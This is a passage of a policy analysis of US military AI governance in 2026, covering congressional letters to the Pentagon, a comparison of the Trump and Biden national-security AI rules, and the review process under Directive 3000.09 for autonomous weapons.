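Warren, who also sits on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth on July 6 about the agreements that the Pentagon had announced on May 1 with eight companies: SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (Warren, 2026). The agreements allow the Pentagon to run the companies' AI on two tiers of classified network. One handles information up to the secret level, and the other holds more tightly restricted material (MeriTalk).

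Warren's main complaint was that outsiders could not tell what the deals permit. The Pentagon had disclosed little except that it may put the technology to any "lawful operational use". Warren argued that this standard protects people only as far as the law does. She pointed out that no statute forbids lethal autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon already buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal information.

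She also criticised how the Pentagon measures success. In its announcement, the Pentagon boasted that 1.3 million staff had written tens of millions of prompts in five months. Those figures show that people are using the tools, but not whether the answers are right. In two of her ten questions, she asked how the Pentagon chooses a model for a given job and how it compares the accuracy of rival models.

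Warren first asked for the full text of all eight contracts, including changes proposed during negotiations, and whether their terms were identical. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower terms that it had not offered Anthropic in February. If it had, officials would find it harder to argue that Anthropic's limits were unacceptable in themselves. Warren also asked why the Pentagon chose Reflection, which had not yet released a model publicly, and whether officials had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives.

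The questions about use cover three subjects:

- On weapons, whether the Pentagon deploys or plans to deploy AI in any military context without human oversight, and how it would then prevent harm to civilians.
- On targeting, whether AI helps to select targets at any stage, which tools do so, and how anyone checks the information they produce.
- On surveillance, whether the Pentagon uses AI to analyse bulk data about Americans, including location records it has bought, or to choose Americans to watch.

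In the surveillance passage, Warren says intelligence agencies call the purchased datasets "incidental collection", but that term normally refers to Americans' communications that an agency picks up while monitoring a foreign target. Buying data from a broker is deliberate. The mistake matters little because she asks about the purchases separately. If she had asked only about "incidental" surveillance, officials could have answered without mentioning them.

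Warren's question about Directive 3000.09 is stranger, because she asked whether the Pentagon "plan[s] to modify" it a month after Trump had publicly ordered an update and more than three weeks after Gallego had written to Hegseth about that order. Her staff may have missed the order, or she may have wanted Hegseth to commit himself in writing. Either way, he could have answered "yes" without revealing anything new. In a much better follow-up, she asked how the Pentagon decides what counts as an "appropriate" level of human judgement over the use of force, the phrase on which the directive's main requirement depends.

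The companion letter went to the heads of seven of the eight companies. It did not go to OpenAI, possibly because Warren had written to it in March. Warren (2026) asked each company for its signed agreement and for answers to ten further questions, including whether the deal covers intelligence agencies such as the NSA and whether it forbids use in immigration enforcement. She also asked what a company's security-cleared staff can see of the queries the military runs in a classified system. A company that cannot see how customers use its model cannot know whether they are following its terms.

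The last question was whether a company may stop a particular use that its safety staff believe crosses a red line. The memo's no-disable clause shows that the administration wants the answer to be no, but the May agreements predate the memo and may not have included such a clause. Warren also asked for any later modifications, which could have shown whether the Pentagon had begun adding the clause to existing contracts, though she did not make that connection herself.

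### Gallego's letter

Gallego (2026) cites NSPM-11 in his first sentence. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that he is a Marine Corps combat veteran. His argument is almost entirely military and does not mention civil liberties.

He begins with the purpose of Directive 3000.09, which is to ensure that weapons function as intended, operate only within a defined area, can be stopped, and resist enemy manipulation. He argues that if a rewrite of the directive weakened the reviews behind those requirements, autonomous weapons would be more likely to hit American troops, allied forces or civilians in host countries. A host government might then restrict or end American access to its bases and airspace. An adversary that understood this would have a motive to cause such an incident by tampering with a system the Pentagon had fielded hastily.

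Gallego shrewdly presents safeguards as a military asset, since Hegseth is more likely to care about losing an air base than about a breach of procedure. His claim about adversaries has the least support. He gives no example of a state that has tried such sabotage, and he asks whether the Pentagon has studied the possibility. But his argument does not depend on sabotage, since an ordinary malfunction that killed civilians in an allied country could have much the same diplomatic effect.

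Gallego's objection to the 90-day deadline is weaker. The deadline is for writing a policy, not for testing a weapon, and a policy written quickly could keep every existing test. But haste makes it easier to overlook something, and Gallego also cited the memo's aims of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial and open-source AI.

Those aims come from the general policy in Section 2, which the new directive must fit, not from the update order itself. Gallego's letter cites the sections separately, but Senator Gallego's office (2026) combined them in its press release, which says Trump ordered the update to "eliminate unnecessary barriers". Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) went further and reported that Gallego said the update will increase the risk to civilians. The letter attributes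 that risk only to "any update that significantly reduces safeguards".

He put six questions to Hegseth:

- How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, whether from a weapon or from targeting recommendations made by AI software?
- Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use autonomous-weapons incidents to undermine American access to allied territory? If so, he wanted the assessment.
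- How is it balancing rapid adoption against the risk that an adversary manipulates a system to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths?
- What safeguards protect civilians in host countries?
- Has it told allies about autonomous weapons that it bases in their territory or moves through it, and how often?
- Who is responsible for limiting civilian harm from these systems, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon unit, have its own staff for the job?

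Several of these questions are hard to evade because they have yes-or-no answers, such as whether an assessment or dedicated staff exist. The last question relates to a concern Warren raised in July, when she told the companies that Hegseth had "decimated" the Pentagon's offices for preventing civilian harm. If she is right, a directive could keep its written safeguards while few people remained to carry them out.

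Gallego's concern about targeting recommendations goes beyond the directive, which is about weapons. NOTUS noted that the directive does not set specific testing rules for AI, and described an American strike early in the Iran war that hit a girls' school after reportedly outdated data labelled it a military site. Bad information can kill civilians even when a person fires the weapon, so a strict directive on autonomous weapons would not fully address his concern.

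In an interview with NOTUS, Gallego made a political argument that was not in the letter. He said that if AI takes people out of the decision to kill, killing and going to war both become easier, a concern that would apply even if the weapons worked perfectly.

### Whether anyone replied

In mid-June, before his deadline had passed, Gallego told NOTUS that Hegseth's office had not yet answered him. It is not clear whether he received a reply later. A Pentagon official said in a statement to NOTUS that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command. The official attributed the human in the loop to Directive 3000.09. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", so this is a loose reading, though it may be fair if the official meant "in the loop"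 in Horowitz's broad sense. The statement addresses none of Gallego's six questions.

Neither the Pentagon nor the companies are publicly known to have replied to Warren's July letters. This is weak evidence that they didn't, since the Pentagon could have replied privately. When DefenseScoop asked about an earlier letter from Warren about the Pentagon's contract with xAI, a spokesperson said that the department "responds directly to the author". A reply could also be classified, although Warren had asked for unclassified answers as far as practicable.

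In March, Senator Warren wrote to the Pentagon and OpenAI about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a national security risk and about OpenAI's new contract (Senator Warren's office, *Warren Opens Investigation into Pentagon's Designation of Anthropic As National Security Risk*, 2026). More than three months later, she told Hegseth that the Pentagon had still given no details of the contracts beyond the "lawful operational use" standard.

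Neither senator could compel an answer, because a letter from an individual member of Congress has no legal force. Committees can issue subpoenas, but Republicans chaired them in 2026, so Warren and Gallego would have needed Republican help. Publicity was the main pressure available to them, and *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (Senator Warren's office, 2026) urged the companies to release their contracts in full.

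On October 29, the senior Democrats on two House committees requested a closed-door briefing on AI in military operations, including vendor contracts, cybersecurity safeguards and document retention (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). Democratic senators separately told defence officials that the Pentagon had put adoption ahead of governance, and that this may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations, according to Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*.

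### Other members of Congress

It is hard to find another member of Congress who responded to the memo by name. Senator Mark Kelly, Gallego's fellow Arizona Democrat, comes close. Within days of the signing, he added an amendment on human responsibility to the Senate's defence bill. Small Wars Journal interpreted the amendment as effectively overriding the memo, but did not quote Kelly on the memo itself. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat who wrote some of the bill's AI provisions, told NOTUS that the law is not keeping up with the technology and that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". She was arguing for legislation and did not mention Trump's memo.

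Among Republicans, Mike Rounds came closest to responding. He defended frequent revision of the weapons policy and told NOTUS that any discussion of it has to include what adversaries are doing, because the United States will have to respond to their new capabilities. That position is consistent with the annual reviews required by the memo. It is unclear from these remarks whether he would accept a rewrite that dropped existing tests.

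Other Republicans raised related issues. At a hearing on June 3, Representative Michael McCaul of Texas asked why the Treasury, rather than the government's cybersecurity agency, would run the clearinghouse in the executive order. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan joined two Democrats in July on a bill to keep the final decision on lethal force with humans. Republican silence on the memo is therefore poor evidence that the party's members want fewer limits on military AI. They can also seek such limits through a bill without criticising the president by name.

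## Whether the memo removed safeguards

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) accused the White House of "Removing Guardrails on AI" in the title of its June 9 statement. NSM-25 came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI, singled out others for more scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing their risks. Trump cancelled it, and NSPM-11 contains no equivalent. Agencies must still keep their use of AI "consistent with" the Constitution and privacy law, but EPIC complains that they get little information about how to do so.

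The strongest version of this argument is about timing. Agencies would have to obey the Constitution even if neither president had written anything, but the 2024 framework also required checks before an agency used a risky system, when officials could still fix a problem. Without those checks, a breach may come to light only after it has caused harm, or never if the programme is secret.

EPIC goes too far when it claims that most of the memo's content works against people's rights. Much of the text is about computing facilities, training, recruitment and the theft of models, which have little bearing on rights. EPIC also leaves out Section 3(c), which gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy. EPIC could more accurately charge that Trump removed detailed rules immediately and ordered replacements, leaving most of their content to others.

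EPIC seems to have been almost alone among civil-liberties groups in criticising the memo by name. Comparable statements from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Brennan Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology or Human Rights Watch are hard to find. The closest parallel is a dispute over civilian contracts. According to EPIC's *Government AI Use* page, on August 3 EPIC and three other groups asked the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to drop "unbiased AI principles" from its draft contract terms because they were ill-defined. The memo's ban on embedding "ideological bias" is open to the same objection.

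### What the Biden rules required

NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), told agencies to manage particular risks, including harm to privacy, unlawful discrimination and operators who trust a system too much. Biden left most of the detail to the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which applied wherever AI was part of a national security system. It prohibited agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose to:

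- track or profile people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights, such as free speech;
- unlawfully suppress speech or access to a lawyer, or unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion;
- infer a person's emotions without a lawful and justified reason, or infer traits such as religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data (for example, face scans) alone;
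- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- estimate casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
- issue intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning its readers;
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

A use of AI was "high-impact" if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to things such as national security, civil liberties, privacy or safety. Examples included identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their liberty or job. An agency could put AI to such a use only after it had weighed the benefits against the risks, examined the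 quality of the data, tested the system in realistic conditions, looked for harmful bias and trained the operators. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

Each agency also needed a chief AI officer to oversee compliance and a governance board that included privacy and civil-liberties officials. Every year the agency had to send the president's national security adviser a list of its high-impact AI uses. Directive 3000.09 continued to govern autonomous weapons.

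These rules had many loopholes. The word "solely" let an agency avoid a ban if it had a second reason for what it was doing. The bans on suppressing speech and on discrimination covered only conduct that was already unlawful, and critics could find the same defect in Trump's surveillance clause. In Just Security, a contributor who had co-written the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights asked whether NSM-25 meaningfully restricted national security AI, and answered "kind of, maybe" because it had so many exceptions. Like Trump's memo, NSM-25 gave nobody a right to enforce it in court.

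### What Trump dropped and what he kept

The table compares the public texts. Each president also provided for a classified annex, which may contain more.

| Subject | Biden's memorandum and framework | Trump's memo |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No tracking based solely on the exercise of constitutional rights; extra checks on real-time biometric tracking | No "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance |
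| Nuclear weapons | A human in the loop for critical actions | No provision |
| Casualty estimates | Rigorous testing and trained oversight | No specific provision |
| Immigration | No final decisions by AI | No provision |
| Testing | Realistic tests before any high-impact use | Tests for AI systems generally, with no rule that they come before use |
| Bias | Checks for unlawful discrimination and unequal performance across groups | No "ideological bias" |
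| Waivers | Excuse an AI system from a minimum practice | Excuse a company from the termination clause |
| Inventories and public reports | Yearly list of high-impact uses; yearly public count of waivers | Left to the new governance policy |
| Responsible people | Chief AI officers, governance boards, privacy officials | Commanders, directors and agency heads |

The missing nuclear rule may not be the most important loss, though it sounds the most alarming. The memo does not permit anyone to hand a launch decision to software, and Trump defines the chain of command as consisting of individuals. The defence policy law for fiscal 2025 also contains a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. But the Biden rule also covered actions critical to *informing* the president. People in the chain of command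 can still pass along a false warning from an AI system that none of them has checked.

The rule on casualty estimates is probably the more serious loss. Software that predicts how many civilians a strike will kill is not a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 does not obviously cover it. The law of war still requires commanders to take precautions, and the Pentagon has its own procedures for estimating collateral damage. But the framework required rigorous testing of any AI used for these estimates, and the memo does not.

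Trump's testing requirement is broader than Biden's in that it isn't limited to high-impact uses, but its purpose is narrower. The White House wants tests to assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability, which matter mainly to a system's user. Biden's tests also had to look for errors that affect some groups more than others. Under Biden's framework, an agency was not supposed to use a high-impact system until tests had confirmed that it worked as intended. Shanahan, who liked the memo's emphasis on testing, warned in Breaking Defense that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen".

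The Biden rules did not guarantee independent testing either. They called for a reviewer who had not been directly involved in developing the system, but only where practicable, and the agency's own chief AI officer could do the review.

Both presidents allowed waivers of up to a year, but for different things. Under Biden, a chief AI officer could excuse a system from one of the minimum practices after consulting privacy or other officials and writing down the reasons. The officer then had three days to tell the head of the department and the national security adviser. Under Trump, an agency head can excuse a company from losing its contracts, and has 30 days to report the waiver. Trump's memo does not require a risk assessment, so officials no longer need a waiver to skip one.

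Biden's policy also required the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to publish an annual count of waivers. Privacy officers had to describe the waivers in reports that, by statute, also go to Congress. The count would not have identified the systems involved, but a sudden rise would have given members of Congress a reason to ask about it.

### Surveillance with data that agencies buy

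Surveillance is a good test of the critics' argument because Trump did include a prohibition in this area. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) ranks it among the clearest civil-liberties commitments in any American AI policy, but notes that it has no oversight mechanism or reporting duty. The praise is hard to accept because other rules determine what the ban covers.

The word "unauthorized" extends the ban to breaches of executive orders and internal procedures. Intelligence agencies must follow these rules, which can be stricter than the statutes. But the executive branch can rewrite its own procedures. In its fact sheet, the White House leaves the word out and promises only not to conduct "unlawful surveillance against the American people". Klare likewise describes the ban as protecting US citizens, although the clause is not limited to any nationality.

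This leaves open, for example, the purchase of location and browsing records, which phone apps and advertisers collect and data brokers sell. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it bought. Civil-liberties groups dispute that reading, but an agency that accepts it can buy the records without a warrant and consider the purchase lawful.

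AI makes such purchases far more revealing. A broker may sell records without names, but if a phone spends every night at one address and every working day at another, its owner is usually easy to identify. An analyst could do this for a handful of phones, but with AI, an agency could do it for a whole city and match the results to browsing histories or social-media accounts. The agency might not have to collect anything new, so rules about collection might never apply.

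Suppose an agency buys a month of location records and has a model pick out people who attended several protests near military bases. The Biden framework would have forbidden this if the agency's only reason was that they had protested. If the agency was also looking for someone who had damaged a fence, the search would probably have been allowed, because the prohibition included the word "solely". Using the results to classify people as security threats would still have counted as high-impact, at least if it could affect their liberty or jobs. The agency would have had to assess the risks to privacy, document where the data came from and test whether the model picked out the wrong people. It would also have had to list the system in its annual inventory, even if a waiver excused it from some of these steps.

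Under Trump's memo, the agency's lawyers would ask whether the search was lawful and authorised. If they decided it was, the agency would still have to test the software, and a commander would be answerable for its use. But the public text would not require anyone to consider whether the search justified the loss of privacy.

The lawyers would have some limits to apply. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records that agencies may keep on how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, though it has exceptions, including one for authorised law enforcement. In May 2024 the director of national intelligence issued a policy on commercial data that adds safeguards for sensitive records. That policy predates NSM-25, so Trump's memo presumably did not cancel it, but any director could cancel it.

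Biden did not solve the problem either, since his rules did not restrict the purchases themselves. In NSM-25 he told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to review their policies on several matters, including models trained on commercial data and on personal information about Americans. He also ordered the Justice Department to write guidance on the constitutional questions that arise when intelligence agencies acquire and use AI. These orders at least made particular officials responsible for finding an answer, and Trump's memo has no equivalent.

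EPIC also objects to the memo's references to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections cover noncitizens, such as permanent residents, too. EPIC is right about the protections, but the wording probably has little legal effect, because the memo separately requires agencies to respect the Constitution and a president cannot narrow a statute by describing it loosely. EPIC could have made a stronger case by citing two of the framework's rules that Trump dropped. One kept AI from making final immigration decisions, and the other presumed that AI with a significant influence on those decisions was high-impact.

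### The reply that law and accountability remain

The White House fact sheet calls civil liberties and constitutional protections "non-negotiable" and says commanders and agency heads remain accountable for them. Some outside commentators support this reply. Horowitz, in CFR's article, saw more continuity than change. Rocco, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the memo a meaningful step towards modernising defence and intelligence institutions.

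Klare goes further and argues that the memo shows growing caution and introduces restraints and guardrails, but he is comparing it with Trump's more hands-off policies of 2025. Compared with NSM-25, the surveillance ban adds little to existing law, and the termination clause restrains suppliers, not the government. Klare and EPIC can both be right about the direction of policy because they judge the memo against different earlier policies.

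By dropping the framework's documentation requirements, Trump made it harder to enforce the accountability he kept. To hold a commander responsible for a bad decision, an investigator needs to know what the AI system was for, how it performed in tests and who approved its use. The framework had required agencies to record this information for high-impact systems.

Agencies may barely have begun to follow the rules that Trump cancelled. This would be a better reply, but the administration has not made it. Agencies had 180 days from October 24, 2024, to adopt the minimum practices, so the deadline fell on April 22, 2025, three months into Trump's term. By then he had revoked the executive order under which Biden issued NSM-25 and, as Klare recounts, told officials to end Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI. NSM-25 remained formally in force until June 2026, but few agencies would have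 wanted to build a costly compliance system for a policy that the president plainly disliked. There is little public evidence of how many did. If very few did, the memo changed less in practice than a comparison of the texts suggests, although it also removed a standard that inspectors general could have used against agencies that ignored the rules.

Some duties also remain in statute, such as the requirement that agencies have privacy and civil-liberties officers. The fiscal 2026 defence law requires the Pentagon to develop standards for its use of AI and set up a steering committee of senior officials (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). These duties do not depend on NSM-25, so Trump could not cancel them by memorandum. But a committee that can write policy is a poor substitute for a rule that already forbids something, so EPIC's central charge holds up, at least for the written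 rules.

### The replacement policy

The governance policy in Section 3(c) could restore much of what Trump removed, because its drafters are supposed to follow, where appropriate, M-25-21, the budget office's April 2025 memorandum on civilian AI. M-25-21 kept the category of high-impact AI and requires civilian agencies to test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators and provide human oversight. The administration could hardly object in principle to similar practices for national security systems. The list of prohibited uses is less likely to return, because M-25-21 has nothing comparable. The drafters may also leave out whatever they consider inappropriate for secret work.

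The policy was due on September 3, but no published version was known by early December. Officials may have issued it privately, since the Committee on National Security Systems does not publish everything it writes, or they may be late.

The classified annex had the same deadline, and the public was not expected to see it. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) points out that this secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how the rules on human oversight will change.

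The gap in the rules remains until a new policy takes effect. Under the White House framework, all federal use of AI fell under either the budget office's rules or the framework itself. Trump has cancelled the framework, and the budget office's current rules do not cover national security systems, so AI on a classified military network now falls under neither. The department that runs the network may have its own rules, but their status is uncertain. Biden had told departments to write guidance under NSM-25, and Trump rescinded NSM-25 together with "associated guidance", which could include theirs. Agencies can keep following the old practices voluntarily, but an official who wants to skip them can argue that they are no longer binding.

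## What should happen to the rules on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is still in force, unlike the rules that Trump cancelled in June. It is the Pentagon's own policy, more than a decade older than NSM-25, and Trump told the secretary of defence to update it. Supporters and critics often describe the directive as stricter than it is, which makes it hard to tell what an update could remove.

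### What the directive requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the Department of Defense's original directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), in November of that year. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted it, annotates its first major update, the January 2023 revision, in *Noteworthy*. Experts told Breaking Defense that the revision added no major limits but turned a vague review process into one that officials could follow, with a flow chart and a working group to advise them.

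The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which contains the current rules, classifies weapons by how much of the targeting a person does. The "loop" labels in the table are common in public debate, and the Congressional Research Service matches them to the department's categories.

| Category | Who selects the target | Common label | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects a target or a specific group of targets, and the weapon may then track and hit them by itself | Human in the loop | No |
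| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can step in and stop it | Human on the loop | Yes, except for some defensive uses against equipment |
| Other autonomous | The weapon, once activated | Human out of the loop | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against equipment |

All three kinds must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement before launch, by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon whose behaviour he understands. The weapon may then choose its own targets. A 2018 government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. It might therefore be appropriate to send an autonomous drone over a desert that holds only enemy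 armour, but not over a town.

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. In a March note on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that the requirement for human judgement "does not mean" that a weapon operates with a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* addressed the same misconception before the 2023 revision, pointing out that the phrase never appears in Pentagon policy. It does not appear in the 2023 text either. The rewrite therefore has no human-in-the-loop rule to delete, but it could delete a set of tests and approvals.

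The testing rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. Testers must try each system in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles.

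### A drone that picks its own targets

Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches an area for up to forty minutes for one model of enemy tank and attacks any it finds without human approval. The Department of Defense rules would apply to it as follows. The shortcuts are hypothetical because no draft of the new directive is public.

1. Programme staff decide which category the drone belongs to. The operator has chosen an area and a model of tank but not particular tanks, and the directive's glossary states that a model of tank is not a "specific target group". The drone is therefore autonomous, and no exemption fits a lethal weapon used to attack. If a rewrite let a type of vehicle count as a target group, the drone would become semi-autonomous and skip every senior approval below.
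2. Engineers design it and experiment. They need no senior approval until "formal development", which for smaller programmes begins after the preliminary design review. There is little here for a faster rule to remove.
3. Before formal development, three officials must approve the drone: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that it will stay within its limits of time and area, and that it will otherwise break off or ask for instructions. They also check that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. A faster rule could drop this stage or delegate it to the Army.
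4. The Army tests the drone, including against decoys, jamming and hacking. A faster rule could allow more simulation and fewer field trials. Testing could also shrink without any change to the directive, because the administration's budget request would cut the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds, as Liang reports.
5. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman review the drone again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. They need demonstrated results in place of plans, a completed legal review, trained operators, and proof that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it misbehaves. A faster rule could treat silence after thirty days as approval. It could also narrow the definition of "fielding", which now includes prototypes in operational use, so that the Army could send the drone to war as an experiment.
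6. The enemy starts disguising its tanks, and the contractor retrains the drone's recognition software. The Army must test the new version. If the algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures now differ so much that the drone falls outside its earlier approval, both senior reviews start again. A faster rule could approve a range of updates in advance.
7. If the need is urgent, any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence for a waiver at any point. It removes the senior approvals but not the duty to test or the requirement for human judgement. A looser rule could extend waivers to testing, or let more people grant them.

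The case for speed is strongest at step 6, because an enemy may change its camouflage faster than three senior officials can meet. Dropping step 3 would save less than it seems to, because an early review can catch a design that has no reliable way to stop an attack while it is still cheap to fix. By step 5, the Army will have spent its money and will want its drone. The change at step 1 is the most worrying, because it would leave the review rules unchanged but send fewer weapons through them.

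### The case for faster rules

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee that policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", according to Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue*. He cited new capabilities, the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran. He wants the rules to distinguish between levels of risk and expects them to change more often than in the past. Michael is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development.

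He mentioned technology to detect and clear mines, but an unarmed robot that does this is already outside the directive. His other example, space-based interceptors that would stop Chinese hypersonic missiles, supports him better. The exemptions for defensive weapons cover local defence, such as protecting a base or a ship, so an interceptor that guarded a whole country would probably need the full senior review even though it fired only at missiles. A rule based on risk could set lighter requirements for it than for a drone that hunts vehicles near a town.

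The number of weapons to review is another reason for change. The administration wants about $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal 2027, up from $225 million. If even a small part of that money produced new autonomous weapons, the same few officials would have many more to review. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, told Michael that the policy has to grow along with the spending. She complained that the Pentagon is combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was never meant to handle. That could just as well be a reason for more review, and she did not ask for looser rules.

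CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, makes the competitive argument that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine while the United States deliberates. They are inconsistent about how far ahead Russia is. Early in the paper, they write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest with its V2U, but they later write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". They recommend experimenting in training and exercises, which the directive does not count as fielding, so much of what they want could start under the present rules.

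The biggest weakness in the case for speed is the lack of public evidence that a senior review has delayed a useful weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the review, and a Pentagon official would not say in January 2023 whether any had. A spokesperson gave DefenseScoop (2023) much the same answer that September. The secrecy also weakens the case for the directive, because its defenders cannot point to a dangerous weapon that reviewers stopped. The Pentagon may have avoided building weapons that would need the review. If so, the process could be deterring bad ideas or good ones, and outsiders cannot tell which.

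On this evidence, the most defensible way to speed up the rules would be to pre-approve limited software updates and lighten the review for defensive weapons that fire only at equipment, without changing the testing requirements. Gallego's warning about friendly fire is mainly about shortened tests, and faster approval by an under secretary would not add to that danger if the tests were sound.

### The case for clearer definitions

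Tan, writing in Just Security, thinks the directive needs tighter definitions but no overhaul. His best example concerns the term "specific target group". A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one, and whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if the drones break the laws of war while doing so.

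The directive is clearer on this than Tan suggests. He infers from the repeated word "particular" that a category such as "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, but complains that the Pentagon does not define how tight a group must be. The glossary expressly excludes general classes and types of target. If the drones have tracked the tanks since the tanks scattered, they are arguably still attacking the group the operator selected. If they have lost track and are looking for anything of the same model, they are choosing targets by type, which makes them autonomous. A swarm that can no longer carry out the attack as its commander intended is also supposed to stop or ask for new instructions.

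That leaves the cases in between, such as drones whose software identifies the same tanks with fairly high confidence. For homing missiles, the directive relies on tactics that "maximize the probability" that the seeker detects only the targets the operator selected, but it sets no minimum probability and no limit on how old the information can be. The Pentagon could add both limits without hampering anyone much.

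Tan's other worry is about weapons that could operate autonomously but do not because of policy. He describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs senior approval, but one "intended" only for semi-autonomous use does not, and the difference may come down to a software setting. A unit whose radio link is jammed has an obvious motive to change that setting. The directive forbids commanders to do so without approval, but it would be unwise to rely on that rule in battle. The Pentagon could close this gap by defining autonomy according to what a weapon can do, but many weapons that nobody plans to use autonomously would then need senior review. Requiring a technical lock on the autonomous mode seems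 a better compromise.

Some of the vagueness is deliberate, as the US mission to the United Nations said of "appropriate levels of human judgment" in a 2016 statement that Tan cites. Flexibility suits that phrase because it guides decisions about thousands of different situations, but "specific target group" needs a precise definition because it determines whether a weapon gets a senior review. Programme staff who want to avoid the review will read any ambiguity in their own favour.

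### The fear of quiet changes

Some critics worry more about how easily officials can get around the rules than about how they are worded. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that the executive can have directives "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without asking Congress. Changes to Directive 3000.09 do not need congressional approval, but the 2024 defence law requires the secretary of defence to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

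Congress added a similar rule for waivers in the fiscal 2026 defence law. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary to report each waiver to the same committees within 30 days, with the rationale, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The rule also covers "any successor directive", so it would still apply if the Pentagon gave the new policy a different number.

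If the Pentagon obeys the law, it can therefore revise or waive the rules without the public knowing, but the committees would find out afterwards. They could reverse the decision only by passing a law or withholding money.

Reinterpretation is a more serious gap. If officials decide that the tank-hunting drone is semi-autonomous, they don't have to send either notice, because they have neither changed nor waived the directive. The drone might also be left out of the annual report on lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon must send the committees until 2029, because it would not officially count as one. The directive does call for a written record of each decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding, but nobody outside the Pentagon automatically receives it. Sending those records to the committees would address much of Tsotniashvili's concern with little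 delay, since they should already exist.

Tsotniashvili wants Congress to put the directive into statute, as the Senate's draft defence bill would do, but warns that this could preserve only "the appearance of human control" unless members add ways to hold people accountable. If the statute copied the present definitions, for example, the classification problem would remain, because the definitions would be just as ambiguous and the same officials would apply them.

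### AI that proposes targets

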